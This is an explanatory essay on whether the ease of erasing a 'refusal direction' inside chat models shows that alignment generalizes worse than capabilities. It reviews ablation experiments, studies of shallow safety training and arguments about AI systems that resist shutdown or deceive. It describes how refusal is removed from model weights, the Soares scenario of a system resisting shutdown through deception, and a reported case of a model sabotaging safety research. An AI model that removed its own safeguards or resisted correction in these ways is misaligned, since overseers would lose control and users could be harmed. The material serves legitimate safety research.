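# Whether a removable refusal switch shows that alignment generalizes worse than capabilities

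## The argument from the refusal switch

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse some requests, usually because an answer looks harmful. In 2024, researchers found that refusal in many openly available chat models depends on a single pattern in the model's internal activity. When they erased the pattern, the models answered most of the harmful requests they had previously refused and largely kept their other knowledge and skills. Some people who study the risks of AI think this result reflects something general about how such systems learn.

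A model's capability is what it knows or can do, whether or not it puts that to use. Its alignment is how closely its conduct and aims match what its developers and users intend and what people value. Both have to generalize, meaning they have to carry over from training to new situations. People who argue that alignment generalizes worse than capability offer removable refusal as one piece of evidence.

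### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how text continues, using a vast body of books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* why such a simple task teaches so much. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 correctly, a model needs the method of long multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference while David secretly wants the same job, it needs some representation of what David wants. The training text also covers shoplifting and phishing, along with people's reasons for condemning them, and a pretrained model learns about both.

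Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting its weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine its behavior, so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, think that post-training mostly refines a persona, which is a character the model enacts, with traits that show across many topics. In their view, pretraining teaches the model to imitate many characters, and post-training determines what kind of character answers the user. Anyone who has the finished model's weights can train it further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is narrow when the examples cover one kind of task, such as writing short programs.

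A model refuses when it declines to carry out a request. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presented the company's first public draft of rules for how its models should behave, gives an everyday example. When a user asks for tips for getting away with shoplifting, OpenAI wants the model to say in one line that it can't help. When a user who runs a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, OpenAI wants the model to list common ones, and refusing would be a mistake. Much the same facts would help both users, and OpenAI concedes that a thief could misuse the advice on deterrence. The model has the knowledge in both conversations, and the refusal only withholds it from the user who plans to steal.

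### Activations and directions

As a model processes text, each of its many layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. A list of several thousand numbers can be treated as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Concepts and behaviors often correspond to a direction in that space, and the further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept or behavior is present. A common way to find a direction, described in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), is to record the activations when the model shows a trait, such as insincere flattery, and when it does not, and then take the difference. Researchers at Anthropic have also mapped a direction, the "Assistant Axis", that corresponds to how closely a model keeps to its assistant persona.

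The refusal direction comes from the same method. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the 2024 blog post that first presented it, describes running a model on a batch of harmful instructions and a batch of harmless ones, averaging the activations for each batch, and subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one. The resulting direction points from the requests a model answers toward the requests it refuses.

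Erasing a direction, which papers call ablation, means removing the part of the activations that lies along it, so that the model can no longer use it. This is roughly like flattening a map of France from north to south. Lille and Marseille keep their east–west positions, but the map no longer shows which is further north. All distinctions along directions at right angles to the erased one remain.

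*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), the full paper that followed the post, reports that erasing the direction from models' activations disabled refusal, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests. This is why it is natural to speak of a switch. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) has since made the picture less simple by describing several distinct refusal directions with a shared core.

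### Soares's claim

The thesis that alignment generalizes worse than capabilities predates the discovery of the refusal switch. Nate Soares stated it in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) as "capabilities generalize further than alignment". At the time, Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, notes that his essay elaborates a point from "AGI Ruin", by the institute's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. The review also covers the opposite claim, that alignment generalizes further.

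Soares predicted that an AI system will at some point become good at things far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, without specific practice in its most impressive feats. He called this the "sharp left turn" and expected the system's good conduct to break down when it happened. He imagined a team that uses games and simulations to train a system to follow its operators' objectives, let them shut it down, and answer moral questions correctly. The training goes well, and the team decides that alignment is easy. Then the system's abilities increase sharply. It still avoids wishful thinking, as it learned to do in training, because that helps with any task. But it stops accepting shutdown and begins to resist, using deception if that is useful.

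Soares's reason is that a learning system is pulled more strongly toward competence than toward good aims. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie many separate facts about dividing up apples. Soares pictures general competence as an "attractor well" that training can reach from many starting points, but a system can reach it with almost any goal. Growing competence also weakens restraints, since staying switched on helps with nearly every goal and a more capable system is better able to act on that. His main analogy is evolution. Natural selection "trained" human ancestors to leave descendants by giving them hunger and sexual desire. Once humans could reason about descendants explicitly, they did not start eating and mating for the sake of their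 genes. They invented condoms, and they also reached the moon, though no ancestor had survived by being good at rocketry.

Soares's forecast concerns a stage at which capabilities generalize very well, and he said in advance that some good news from before that stage would not reassure him. For example, he does not see much evidence either way in a language model that handles moral questions as well as it handles other questions. The refusal switch was also found in models from before that stage, ordinary chat models, so anyone who cites it in support of Soares has to assume that the pattern he predicted already appears in such models on a small scale.

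### The four premises

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* makes a similar argument about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. The essay argues that the rule against helping people do obvious, serious harm is simple and appears throughout the training text, and that developers reinforce it and have strong commercial reasons to make it hold. Models even seem to recognize that a request is bad while they are answering it. Yet they stop refusing when a prompt is different enough from the examples in safety training, so the essay concludes that models have not settled on human values by default.

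With the switch, an edit to the model's insides takes the place of the clever prompt, and the conclusion becomes a comparison with capabilities. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Refusal is cheap to remove.
2. What remains is intact knowledge of how to violate the norm, so the norm was a thin layer on top of that knowledge.
3. Refusal is a fair sample of a model's alignment.
4. What is easy to remove generalizes poorly.

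Therefore, alignment generalizes worse than capabilities.

Researchers test whether refusal is easy to remove (premise 1) by editing a model's activations or weights, or by fine-tuning it, and then counting how often it still refuses. These tests measure removability, which is how little effort it takes to remove a behavior from a model by editing or retraining it. Before the 2024 post, others had already undone safety training by fine-tuning models on malicious examples, so the post did not present easy removal as new. Its method needs no fine-tuning and can make the change permanent by altering the weights. Hobbyists took up the method, and a popular adaptation of it gave rise to the label "abliterated". One of the project's supervisors later counted about 5,000 models with that word in their names on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

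Premise 2 claims that the knowledge is intact after the edit and that the norm was thin. Researchers can check the first claim by giving a model the same tests of knowledge and skill before and after the edit. The second is harder to establish from the model's behavior, because a model might lose its refusals and keep a rich understanding of why the requests were harmful. Internal measurements can help by showing where in the network refusal arises, how much of a reply it governs, and whether it draws on concepts of harm that the model formed in pretraining. The argument works only if refusal is something like a gate that post-training put in front of the knowledge, with little changed behind it. The shoplifting example makes this easy to accept, because the shopkeeper gets the list that the thief is refused.

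Premise 3 extends the argument from one behavior to alignment as a whole. Developers use "alignment" to mean much more than refusing bad requests. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that when OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026, it named five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Refusing to help a shoplifter fits most clearly under harm minimization. To test whether refusal can stand in for the other values, researchers can take a model that has lost its refusals and check whether it has also become less honest, or more willing to cause harm unprompted. Training experiments help too. If training on one kind of conduct changes other kinds, then they are linked, and a sample of conduct is more informative about the rest.

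The remaining step, premise 4, goes from how easily someone can remove a behavior to how well that behavior generalizes to unfamiliar situations when nobody has edited the model. The argument is that a model uses a deep capability such as multiplication in so many places that no single edit will remove it, and the model will still use it on new problems. A shallow habit, on this view, depends on so little of the model that an unfamiliar situation can disrupt it as easily as an edit can. The premise mainly raises a theoretical question about what makes learned behavior generalize and whether the same property makes it hard to remove. Training experiments can check the theory by instilling a behavior, measuring how far it spreads, and then trying to remove it. Because the conclusion compares alignment with capabilities, researchers also need to test how easily the same treatment removes a capability.

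Critics make two main replies. The first is that refusal is a single, narrow behavior that developers train for a certain class of requests, so its loss reveals little about a model's honesty, aims or other values. The second is that narrow training can change a model's whole character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* recounts an experiment in which teaching a model to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. This is a case of emergent misalignment (broad bad conduct that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples), and it suggests that the traits that make up alignment, or its absence, can generalize very far.

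## Experiments that erase or add refusal inside the model

Experiments that edit refusal out of a model provide the most direct evidence on premise 1, that refusal is easy to remove. They also provide evidence on one half of premise 2, that the model's knowledge stays intact.

### A toy case in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations for each request consisted of two numbers instead of several thousand. The activations average (5, 2) for requests the model refuses and (1, 2) for requests it answers. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, 0). Erasing uses only the direction of this difference, so researchers scale it to length one, which gives (1, 0). The second number averages 2 in both groups, so it doesn't contribute to the difference. It might track something unrelated to refusal, such as whether the request concerns chemistry.

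Now take a harmful request at (4, 3). It lies 4 units along the direction (1, 0), and erasing the direction subtracts those 4 units:

(4, 3) − 4 × (1, 0) = (0, 3)

The chemistry number is still 3. Every other request also ends up with 0 as its first number, so the two averages, (5, 2) and (1, 2), both become (0, 2). Whatever later part of the model chooses between refusing and answering can no longer use the first number to tell the groups apart. Adding the original difference of (4, 0) to a harmless request at (1, 3) instead moves it to (5, 3), where the refused requests usually lie.

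The same rule applies in a real model. If x is the full list of activations and r is the direction scaled to length one, the erased version is x − (x · r) r, where x · r measures how far x lies along r.

### Why the two tests together show cause

A difference between averages is only a correlation. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in topic, vocabulary and tone, and the subtraction might pick up any of these instead of whatever makes the model refuse. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Andy Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction causes refusal by erasing it and adding it in 13 open chat models from five families, the largest with 72 billion parameters (weights).

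They first gave the models 100 harmful instructions, and the unedited models refused nearly all of them. Erasing the direction sharply reduced refusals, and a separate safety classifier flagged many of the answers as harmful. One Llama-3 model had declined to write a defamatory article about a president's supposed heroin habit, but after the edit it wrote one in the style of a tabloid. The team then added the direction while the models worked on 100 harmless instructions, and the models began refusing those. For example, when asked how yoga benefits physical health, a Gemma model replied that such information could be dangerous.

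Together, the two experiments show that the direction is part of what produces refusal, which neither would show alone. Erasing the direction might stop refusals by damaging the model generally, but that would not explain why adding it makes the model refuse a question about yoga. Adding it might cause refusals through a mechanism the model never normally uses, but then erasing it would not stop ordinary refusals, as it does.

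A later paper, *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), tested pushes of different sizes along the refusal direction in eight models. Extra wording at the end of a text made refusal more likely. Pushing the activations back along the refusal direction undid between 41% and 92% of that rise, depending on the model. Pushing them forward on the original text raised refusal by between 4 and 39 percentage points. A half-sized push had a smaller effect in the same direction, and random directions of the same length changed refusal by two points at most.

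The refusal direction also seems to matter when nobody is editing the model. Some jailbreaks append a string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues examined one such string in one small model and found that it lowered activations along the refusal direction to roughly the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left them high.

The name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect, and the team concedes that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger". The yoga reply fits that reading because the model justified its refusal by inventing a hazard.

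Arditi and colleagues put the cost of the edit at under five dollars of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. They needed no examples of harmful answers, but only someone who holds the weights can make the edit. The edit did not always remove refusal, a result that summaries tend to leave out. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, the behavior of the edited Llama-2 models depended heavily on whether they had a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The largest one gave harmful answers to 63% of the requests without its system prompt and to only 4% with it. The system prompt made little difference to the edited Qwen models. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further analysis suggested that its content did not fully explain the difference. The edited Llama-2 models could apparently still refuse through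 some mechanism that the edit had not disabled.

### Knowledge after the edit

To see what else the edit removed, Arditi and colleagues gave the models four standard tests before and after. MMLU asks multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, ARC covers school science, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems. TruthfulQA asks questions that tempt people into repeating popular falsehoods. For the largest model in each family, the scores changed by this many percentage points:

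| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

On the first three tests, the changes are small and go both ways. Only Yi 34B and one of the smaller Qwen models changed by more than chance would readily explain. This is good evidence that general knowledge and reasoning survive, but less direct evidence for premise 2, that knowledge of how to violate the norm survives. The safety classifier detected whether an answer was harmful in kind, but did not check whether its instructions would work. Getting past refusal can reduce accuracy. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried a range of jailbreaks on questions with known answers and found reductions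 from almost nothing to 92%.

The exception is TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, on which scores fell in all five models. Arditi and colleagues point out that its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics that models refuse. An edited model may still be able to identify a conspiracy theory as false but be more likely to repeat it. That would be a loss of alignment rather than capability, and the test score does not distinguish the two.

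Some of the drop comes from erasing more than refusal requires. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) repeated the check on seven models, six of which the 2024 paper had not tested. Erasing the standard direction, the difference between the two averages, lowered TruthfulQA scores by between 3.0 and 8.3 points, mostly more than the 2024 paper had found. The team then searched for directions that would control refusal while disturbing harmless answers as little as possible. Erasing those lowered scores by between 1.8 and 4.4 points, so some of the damage from erasing the standard direction was avoidable. But scores still fell in every model, so "the knowledge stays intact" is a fair summary of the exam scores but slightly overstates the results as a whole.

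### One direction or many

The 2024 paper's title refers to a single direction, but later researchers have disputed that there is only one. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions in the models they searched. A cone is a set of directions fanning out from one point, and here any direction in the set controls refusal. They also found several directions that are independent in a strict sense, meaning that an edit along one leaves the others undisturbed. Directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent in this sense. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so erasing one direction early on can change how far the activations lie along another in later layers.

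Erasing one direction can be enough to stop refusal even if several directions contribute to it. Suppose a model refuses whenever two internal signals add up to more than 5. A harmful request produces 3 on each, for a total of 6, so the model refuses. Erasing either signal leaves 3, and the model answers. A harmless request produces 1 on each, and adding 4 to either signal brings the total to 6, so the model refuses. Testing either signal would therefore reproduce both of the 2024 results, even though neither signal is the only cause of refusal. Nobody has shown that real models work this way, but the example matters for premise 2. A behavior can be easy to break because it needs several things to be in place at once, and in that case the ease of breaking it does not show that the mechanism behind it is small.

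Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. For example, they may lack the information, or the user may have left out part of the question. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Faaiz Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Gemma 2, typical pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Directions computed from different samples of the same kind of refusal scored around 0.95 or higher, so sampling variation doesn't explain the differences between kinds.

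Adding any of the eleven directions still had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The way the model declined varied with the direction. When the researchers pushed Gemma along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, every refusal cited its limits as a text-based program. When they used the direction for incomplete requests, about three quarters of the refusals said the request was unclear.

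Erasing directions separates the kinds of refusal more clearly. According to Joad and colleagues, erasing the safety direction made refusals of harmful requests fall sharply, while the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds was much more effective, turning 70% to 87% of refusals on a common pool of requests into answers, depending on the model. The researchers take this as a sign of a shared core with specialized parts around it. But erasing the safety direction alone reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals on that same pool, which fits poorly with their other results because about two thirds of the pool consisted of requests that break safety or content rules. The evidence that a shared core exists therefore seems stronger than the evidence for any estimate of its size.

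*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result by a different method. It compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals given because the model does not know the answer, using 213 sets of four closely matched requests. Each set had one request of either kind and a harmless, answerable near-copy of each. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. A simple classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their near-copies also sorted the "I don't know" cases correctly 80% to 86% of the time. A classifier trained on the "I don't know" cases sorted the safety cases correctly only 58% to 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The differences between the two kinds grow in the later layers, and Son and colleagues describe a process in which refusal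 is determined first and the reason for it later.

If the overlap is that large, erasing the safety direction should also make a model somewhat less likely to admit ignorance. This may partly explain why truthfulness scores fall, though none of these studies tested the connection.

### Models that keep refusing

Removing refusal works better in some models than in others. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, erased one direction in each of three models from different families, then measured how often the models refused harmful requests and how accurately they answered 48 questions of moral judgment.

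| Model | Refusal rate, before → after | Moral judgment, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.575 → 0 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.0 → 0 | 0.875 → 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.9 → 0.475 | 0.75 → 0.604 |

After the edit, OLMo and Qwen refused none of the requests, although OLMo had refused only slightly more than half of them before. Llama still refused nearly half. The edit changed less of the network than the 2024 edit did, which may partly explain why Llama still refused so many.

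The moral judgment column is more of a problem for premise 2. The small changes in OLMo and Qwen are within the range produced by erasing random directions. Llama went from 36 correct answers to 29, while erasing random directions of the same size left it at about 36. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the edit at half strength, Llama lost about 4 correct answers but its refusal rate did not change, so in this model the edit damaged the ability to tell right from wrong before it removed any refusals.

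The toy case shows how that can happen. Suppose the refused requests had averaged (5, 6) instead of (5, 2). The difference from (1, 2) would then be (4, 4), which involves both numbers. Erasing that direction turns (4, 3) into (0.5, −0.5), so the second number is lost along with the first. An edit removes other knowledge to the extent that the erased direction carries it. Reblitz-Richardson thinks Llama's direction does carry other knowledge, because the model's refusals draw on a wide range of moral content.

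The study found no such switch in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers. The best edit that left its text coherent reversed 4% of its refusals. Another edit removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the output incoherent. This is one model, and a different search might succeed, but it shows that the 2024 result need not carry over to models that reason at length.

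Even where a switch exists, the effect depends on how the refusal direction is erased. When Reblitz-Richardson used a more limited erasure in OLMo, refusals rose from 62 out of 100 requests to 78. The model newly refused 33 requests and stopped refusing 17. Random directions changed none of its decisions, so the refusal direction mattered, but erasing it this way did not switch refusal off. The 17 new answers would also have been little help to someone seeking to do harm, because they began by agreeing and then steered the user elsewhere.

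Deflection of this sort is easy to mistake for compliance. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) studied it in Gemma 2 with questions about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its hidden instructions. Suppressing internal features associated with such questions reduced outright refusals from 65% to 40% of replies and raised deflections from 35% to 50%. Only the remaining 10% were neither. Counting refusals by stock phrases showed a much larger fall, from 100% to 35%, but ratings by a second model showed little change in how much Gemma disclosed. The experiment used at most 20 of these questions, and none asked for anything harmful. Suppressing the features associated with harmful requests did make Gemma measurably more compliant with those requests.

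The 2024 paper is less exposed to this mistake because it also checked the answers for harmful content, so its result was not an artifact of counting refusal phrases. Premise 1 therefore holds for many open chat models. It is weaker as a claim about chat models in general, because the intervention only partly worked on Llama and failed on GPT-OSS.

### What an intervention can and cannot show

If erasing a direction inside the model stops it from refusing, then refusal depends on that direction, just as spoken objections depend on vocal cords that can be numbed while the patient still objects silently. Observing the model from outside could not establish this dependence. But the experiment does not measure how much processing comes before that point, so the same edit could remove a refusal based on a detailed grasp of harm or one based on a few alarming words.

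These experiments also don't reveal the model's other values. Researchers ask the edited model for forbidden things and record whether it supplies them, or they test its abilities. A model that now explains how to pick a lock might still admit its mistakes and warn a user about a dangerous drug interaction, or it might no longer do either. The refusal counts would be the same in both cases.

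## Measurements of how deep refusal lies and what it draws on

Experiments that erase refusal don't settle the other half of premise 2, the claim that the norm is only a thin layer. Some researchers test this claim by comparing a model before and after safety training to see how much it changed. Others look for the internal signals that lead a model to refuse.

### How much safety training changes

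A chat model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared these probabilities in a pretrained Llama model and its safety-trained version on harmful requests. It used KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ. The divergence was about 1.8 at the start of the reply and fell to about 0.5 within twenty tokens. The paper argues that early tokens influence everything after them, so training adjusts the weights behind those tokens most strongly.

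Any yes-or-no decision would produce some of this pattern. Once a reply opens with "I can't help with that", even a model without safety training will probably finish it as a refusal, so the two models differ little after the opening. Writing the opening for the model is a more revealing test. When Bach and colleagues forced the first four tokens of a harmful reply, the safety-trained Llama continued the harmful reply 47.5% of the time.

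*ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this concentration in the first few tokens as an established weakness of current models, but the concentration depends on how developers train them. *ShallowDefend* has the model assess a request before deciding, and the effect of training then spreads across the whole assessment. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely safety training makes each token of an unsafe reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, training in stages raised the average reduction from 3.3 to 9.0 on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, a typical unsafe token went from about 27 to about 8,000 times less likely.

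Depth can also refer to layers of the network. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze every layer of pretrained Llama 2 models except the final one, which turns the last activations into scores for the next token. They trained that layer to imitate the chat version of the same model. This change alone reproduced all of the chat version's measured gain in safety, but only 58% of its gain on arithmetic word problems and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. On a problem about a bakery bill, the altered model set out the steps as neatly as the chat model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

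This is the best evidence that safety is shallower than skill, because the same method gave different results for the two. However, a final layer can treat a burglar's question differently from a locksmith's only if the pretrained activations it receives from the layers below already differ. So the result shows that post-training adds little for safety, but not how much of the model's existing understanding that small addition uses. A thin layer is also easy to put back. Chen and colleagues attached theirs to a model that had lost its safety training and recovered 88% of the effect.

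Post-training can add little information for capabilities too. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, test the idea that models learn nearly all their knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mostly makes it accessible. They define the complexity of a task, C(T), as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. If the program can use a model with weights θ, the complexity becomes C(T | θ), and the information the model holds about the task is the difference:

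I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T | θ)

A program that solved school maths problems from scratch would be very long, because it would have to handle both language and reasoning. Programs that could use a pretrained model performed strongly on some of the tasks tested, which were maths, translation and following instructions, with as little as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so these lengths are upper limits. Reaching the models' best scores sometimes took megabytes or gigabytes before post-training shortened the programs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not measure refusal, but their results mean that needing only a small addition to pretraining is not, by itself, evidence that a behavior is less well founded than a capability.

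### Separate signals for harm and refusal

The team that found the refusal direction left open whether it represented refusal or harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded activations at the last word of the user's request and at the last of the markers that follow it, just before the reply. At the first point, requests grouped mainly by whether they were harmful, and at the second, mainly by whether the model refused them. The models also refused some harmless requests by mistake, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", which Llama 3 refused to answer. Most of these requests grouped with the harmless ones at the first point and with the refused ones at the second.

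To test what the harm and refusal directions each cause, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. The correct answer for a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, was therefore "No", which also sounds like a refusal. Pushing the activations along the harm direction switched the answer to "Certainly", but pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harm direction changed the model's judgment of the request, while the refusal direction mostly made it say no.

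Reblitz-Richardson later tried to repeat this, with mixed results. Pushing along the harm direction switched 33% of replies in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Llama-3.1 it switched 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that matched the size of the push and compared it with random directions.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models started complying with new harmful requests, but the harm signal hardly changed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that removing refusal also removes a model's ability to recognize harm. But in two of the original models, the signal also missed many of the harmful requests that the models accepted. It correctly marked 59% of them in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2, compared with 94% in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues call their work an existence proof and do not claim that every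 model is organized this way.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) also found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that models that had begun a harmful answer usually continued it, but their activations still contained a clear signal of harm far into the text. The signal was easiest to detect when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. In well-aligned models, inserting the marker was often enough to make the model stop and refuse.

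### What refusal draws on in OLMo-3

A sense of harm is narrower than moral understanding. A model might flag a request because of its topic while having a much richer grasp of honesty, fairness and cruelty that does not affect the refusal. Reblitz-Richardson's study tests this possibility most directly. It mainly uses OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developer, Ai2, also releases saved copies from different stages of training.

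The study first looks for a moral representation by taking the average difference in activations between moral and neutral texts, which gives a direction. In the moral text of one illustrative pair, a woman returns the extra change a cashier gave her by mistake. In the neutral text, she only counts her change before leaving the shop. Three collections of texts, including one of fables, gave three directions, which together define a small region of the activation space that the study calls the moral subspace.

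Reblitz-Richardson then tracked this representation across 25 checkpoints of the model. Its cosine similarity to its fully trained form rose from 0.869 early in pretraining to 0.999 by the end of pretraining. The first stage of post-training rotated the representation by about 40 degrees, lowering the similarity to 0.757, where it stayed through the later stages.

The study computed a refusal direction in the chat model and a precursor in the pretrained model, using the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests. The similarity between the two was only 0.155, so the chat model's refusal direction is largely new. This similarity is still above chance, since 95% of comparable random directions scored below 0.070. The precursor had also stabilized late in pretraining without moving closer to the chat model's refusal direction.

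The fair comparison is 0.757 against 0.155, because both numbers describe change across post-training. The study compares 0.155 with 0.999, which describes change within pretraining. The gap between 0.757 and 0.155 is still large, but some of it may reflect where the measurements were taken. The moral directions are measured on the words of a text, while the refusal direction is measured on a marker just before the reply, and the model learns that marker's role in a conversation mainly in post-training.

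Two directions can point different ways even if one signal affects the other, so Reblitz-Richardson tested for an effect by intervening on the model's activations. Reblitz-Richardson wrote matched pairs of requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help handling the employer's money honestly, then ran the model on one request, swapped in activations from the other, and measured how far the internal refusal signal moved. The next step repeated the swap with only the part of the activations along a few moral directions. If the full swap moves the signal by 10 units and the moral part alone moves it by 3, the moral part accounts for 0.3 of the effect. The same procedure measures the moral part's share of the effect on the internal signal behind the model's moral judgments.

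| Moral directions swapped | Share of effect on refusal | Share of effect on moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Swapping moral content along more directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. With sixteen directions, the moral part accounted for 24% of the effect on refusal, so about 76% came from outside the moral representation. Swapping along random directions had almost no effect on judgment or refusal.

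The model's answers are consistent with this. In a separate test, erasing the refusal direction stopped OLMo's refusals and again barely changed its accuracy on moral judgment questions, which fell from 0.75 to 0.73.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on a perception of harm, which is somewhat stronger than the results support. Swapping the harm direction alone reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, about as much as any of the moral swaps, so most of what drives refusal in this model is still unidentified. Something outside the moral representation can also still be morally relevant, because much of the harm direction lies outside it.

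The study has other limits. It is the work of one author, and its four models have between 7 and 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest model in the 2024 refusal study. The table is based on 42 pairs of requests. The study estimates the difference between judgment and refusal at 0.21, but its only interval for that difference runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson's own planning suggested that it would take about 140 pairs to settle whether the difference is real. The leveling-off appeared in both batches of pairs, but the second batch alone was inconclusive. OLMo also declined only about 17% of the requests with the most harmful intent in one test, so it may not be typical of models with stricter safety training.

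Another result suggests that moral judgment and refusal are not wholly separate even in OLMo. When Reblitz-Richardson erased the direction for moral judgment, the model refused 74 out of 100 harmful requests, up from 62. Erasing random directions changed no refusals. The study does not establish whether moral judgment had been suppressing refusals or whether the edit disturbed something close to the refusal mechanism.

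### Llama and the other models

The result for Llama-3.1 was nearly the opposite. At layer 12, the moral part of the swap reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on moral judgment. The harm direction alone reproduced 0.59, and it overlapped with only 3.6% of the moral content that drove refusal. Refusal in this model draws on broad moral content, which would explain why erasing its refusal direction also damaged its moral judgment.

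OLMo's main figures come from layer 16. The gap between refusal and judgment is much smaller at layer 12, where the moral part accounted for 0.43 of the effect on refusal and 0.53 of the effect on judgment. The 76% is therefore a measurement at one layer of one model. Even so, OLMo's 0.43 is about half of Llama's 0.85 at the same layer.

Llama also seems to determine whether to refuse by layer 16, earlier than OLMo does. Removing harmful content from Llama's activations weakened the refusal signal in earlier layers but had no consistent effect at layer 16. In OLMo, the same removal still weakened the signal at that layer.

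Qwen2.5 fell between them. The moral part reproduced 0.54 of the effect on refusal, compared with 0.38 for harm alone, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether Qwen's refusal draws on moral content as broadly as its judgment does. For GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning model that had no clean refusal switch, the study has only correlations, which suggest that its refusal signal is more closely associated with harm than with other moral content.

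### Detecting a topic and acting on it

Some Chinese models censor political topics, which gives researchers another learned policy to study. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes (simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input) to tell questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square from matched controls. These probes scored 100% in all nine models, but probes for telling food from technology also scored 100%, as did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. With 48 examples and about 4,000 dimensions, a classifier can separate almost any two groups.

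A better test is to train the probe on five political topics and try it on a sixth. Eight models scored between 93.8% and 100%, so they have a general representation of politically sensitive subjects. Frank's warning applies to moral representations too. A moral probe that scores 100% at every stage of OLMo's training is weak evidence of understanding. Stronger evidence is that directions learned from one collection of moral texts also work on another, and that the model still answers moral questions after the edit.

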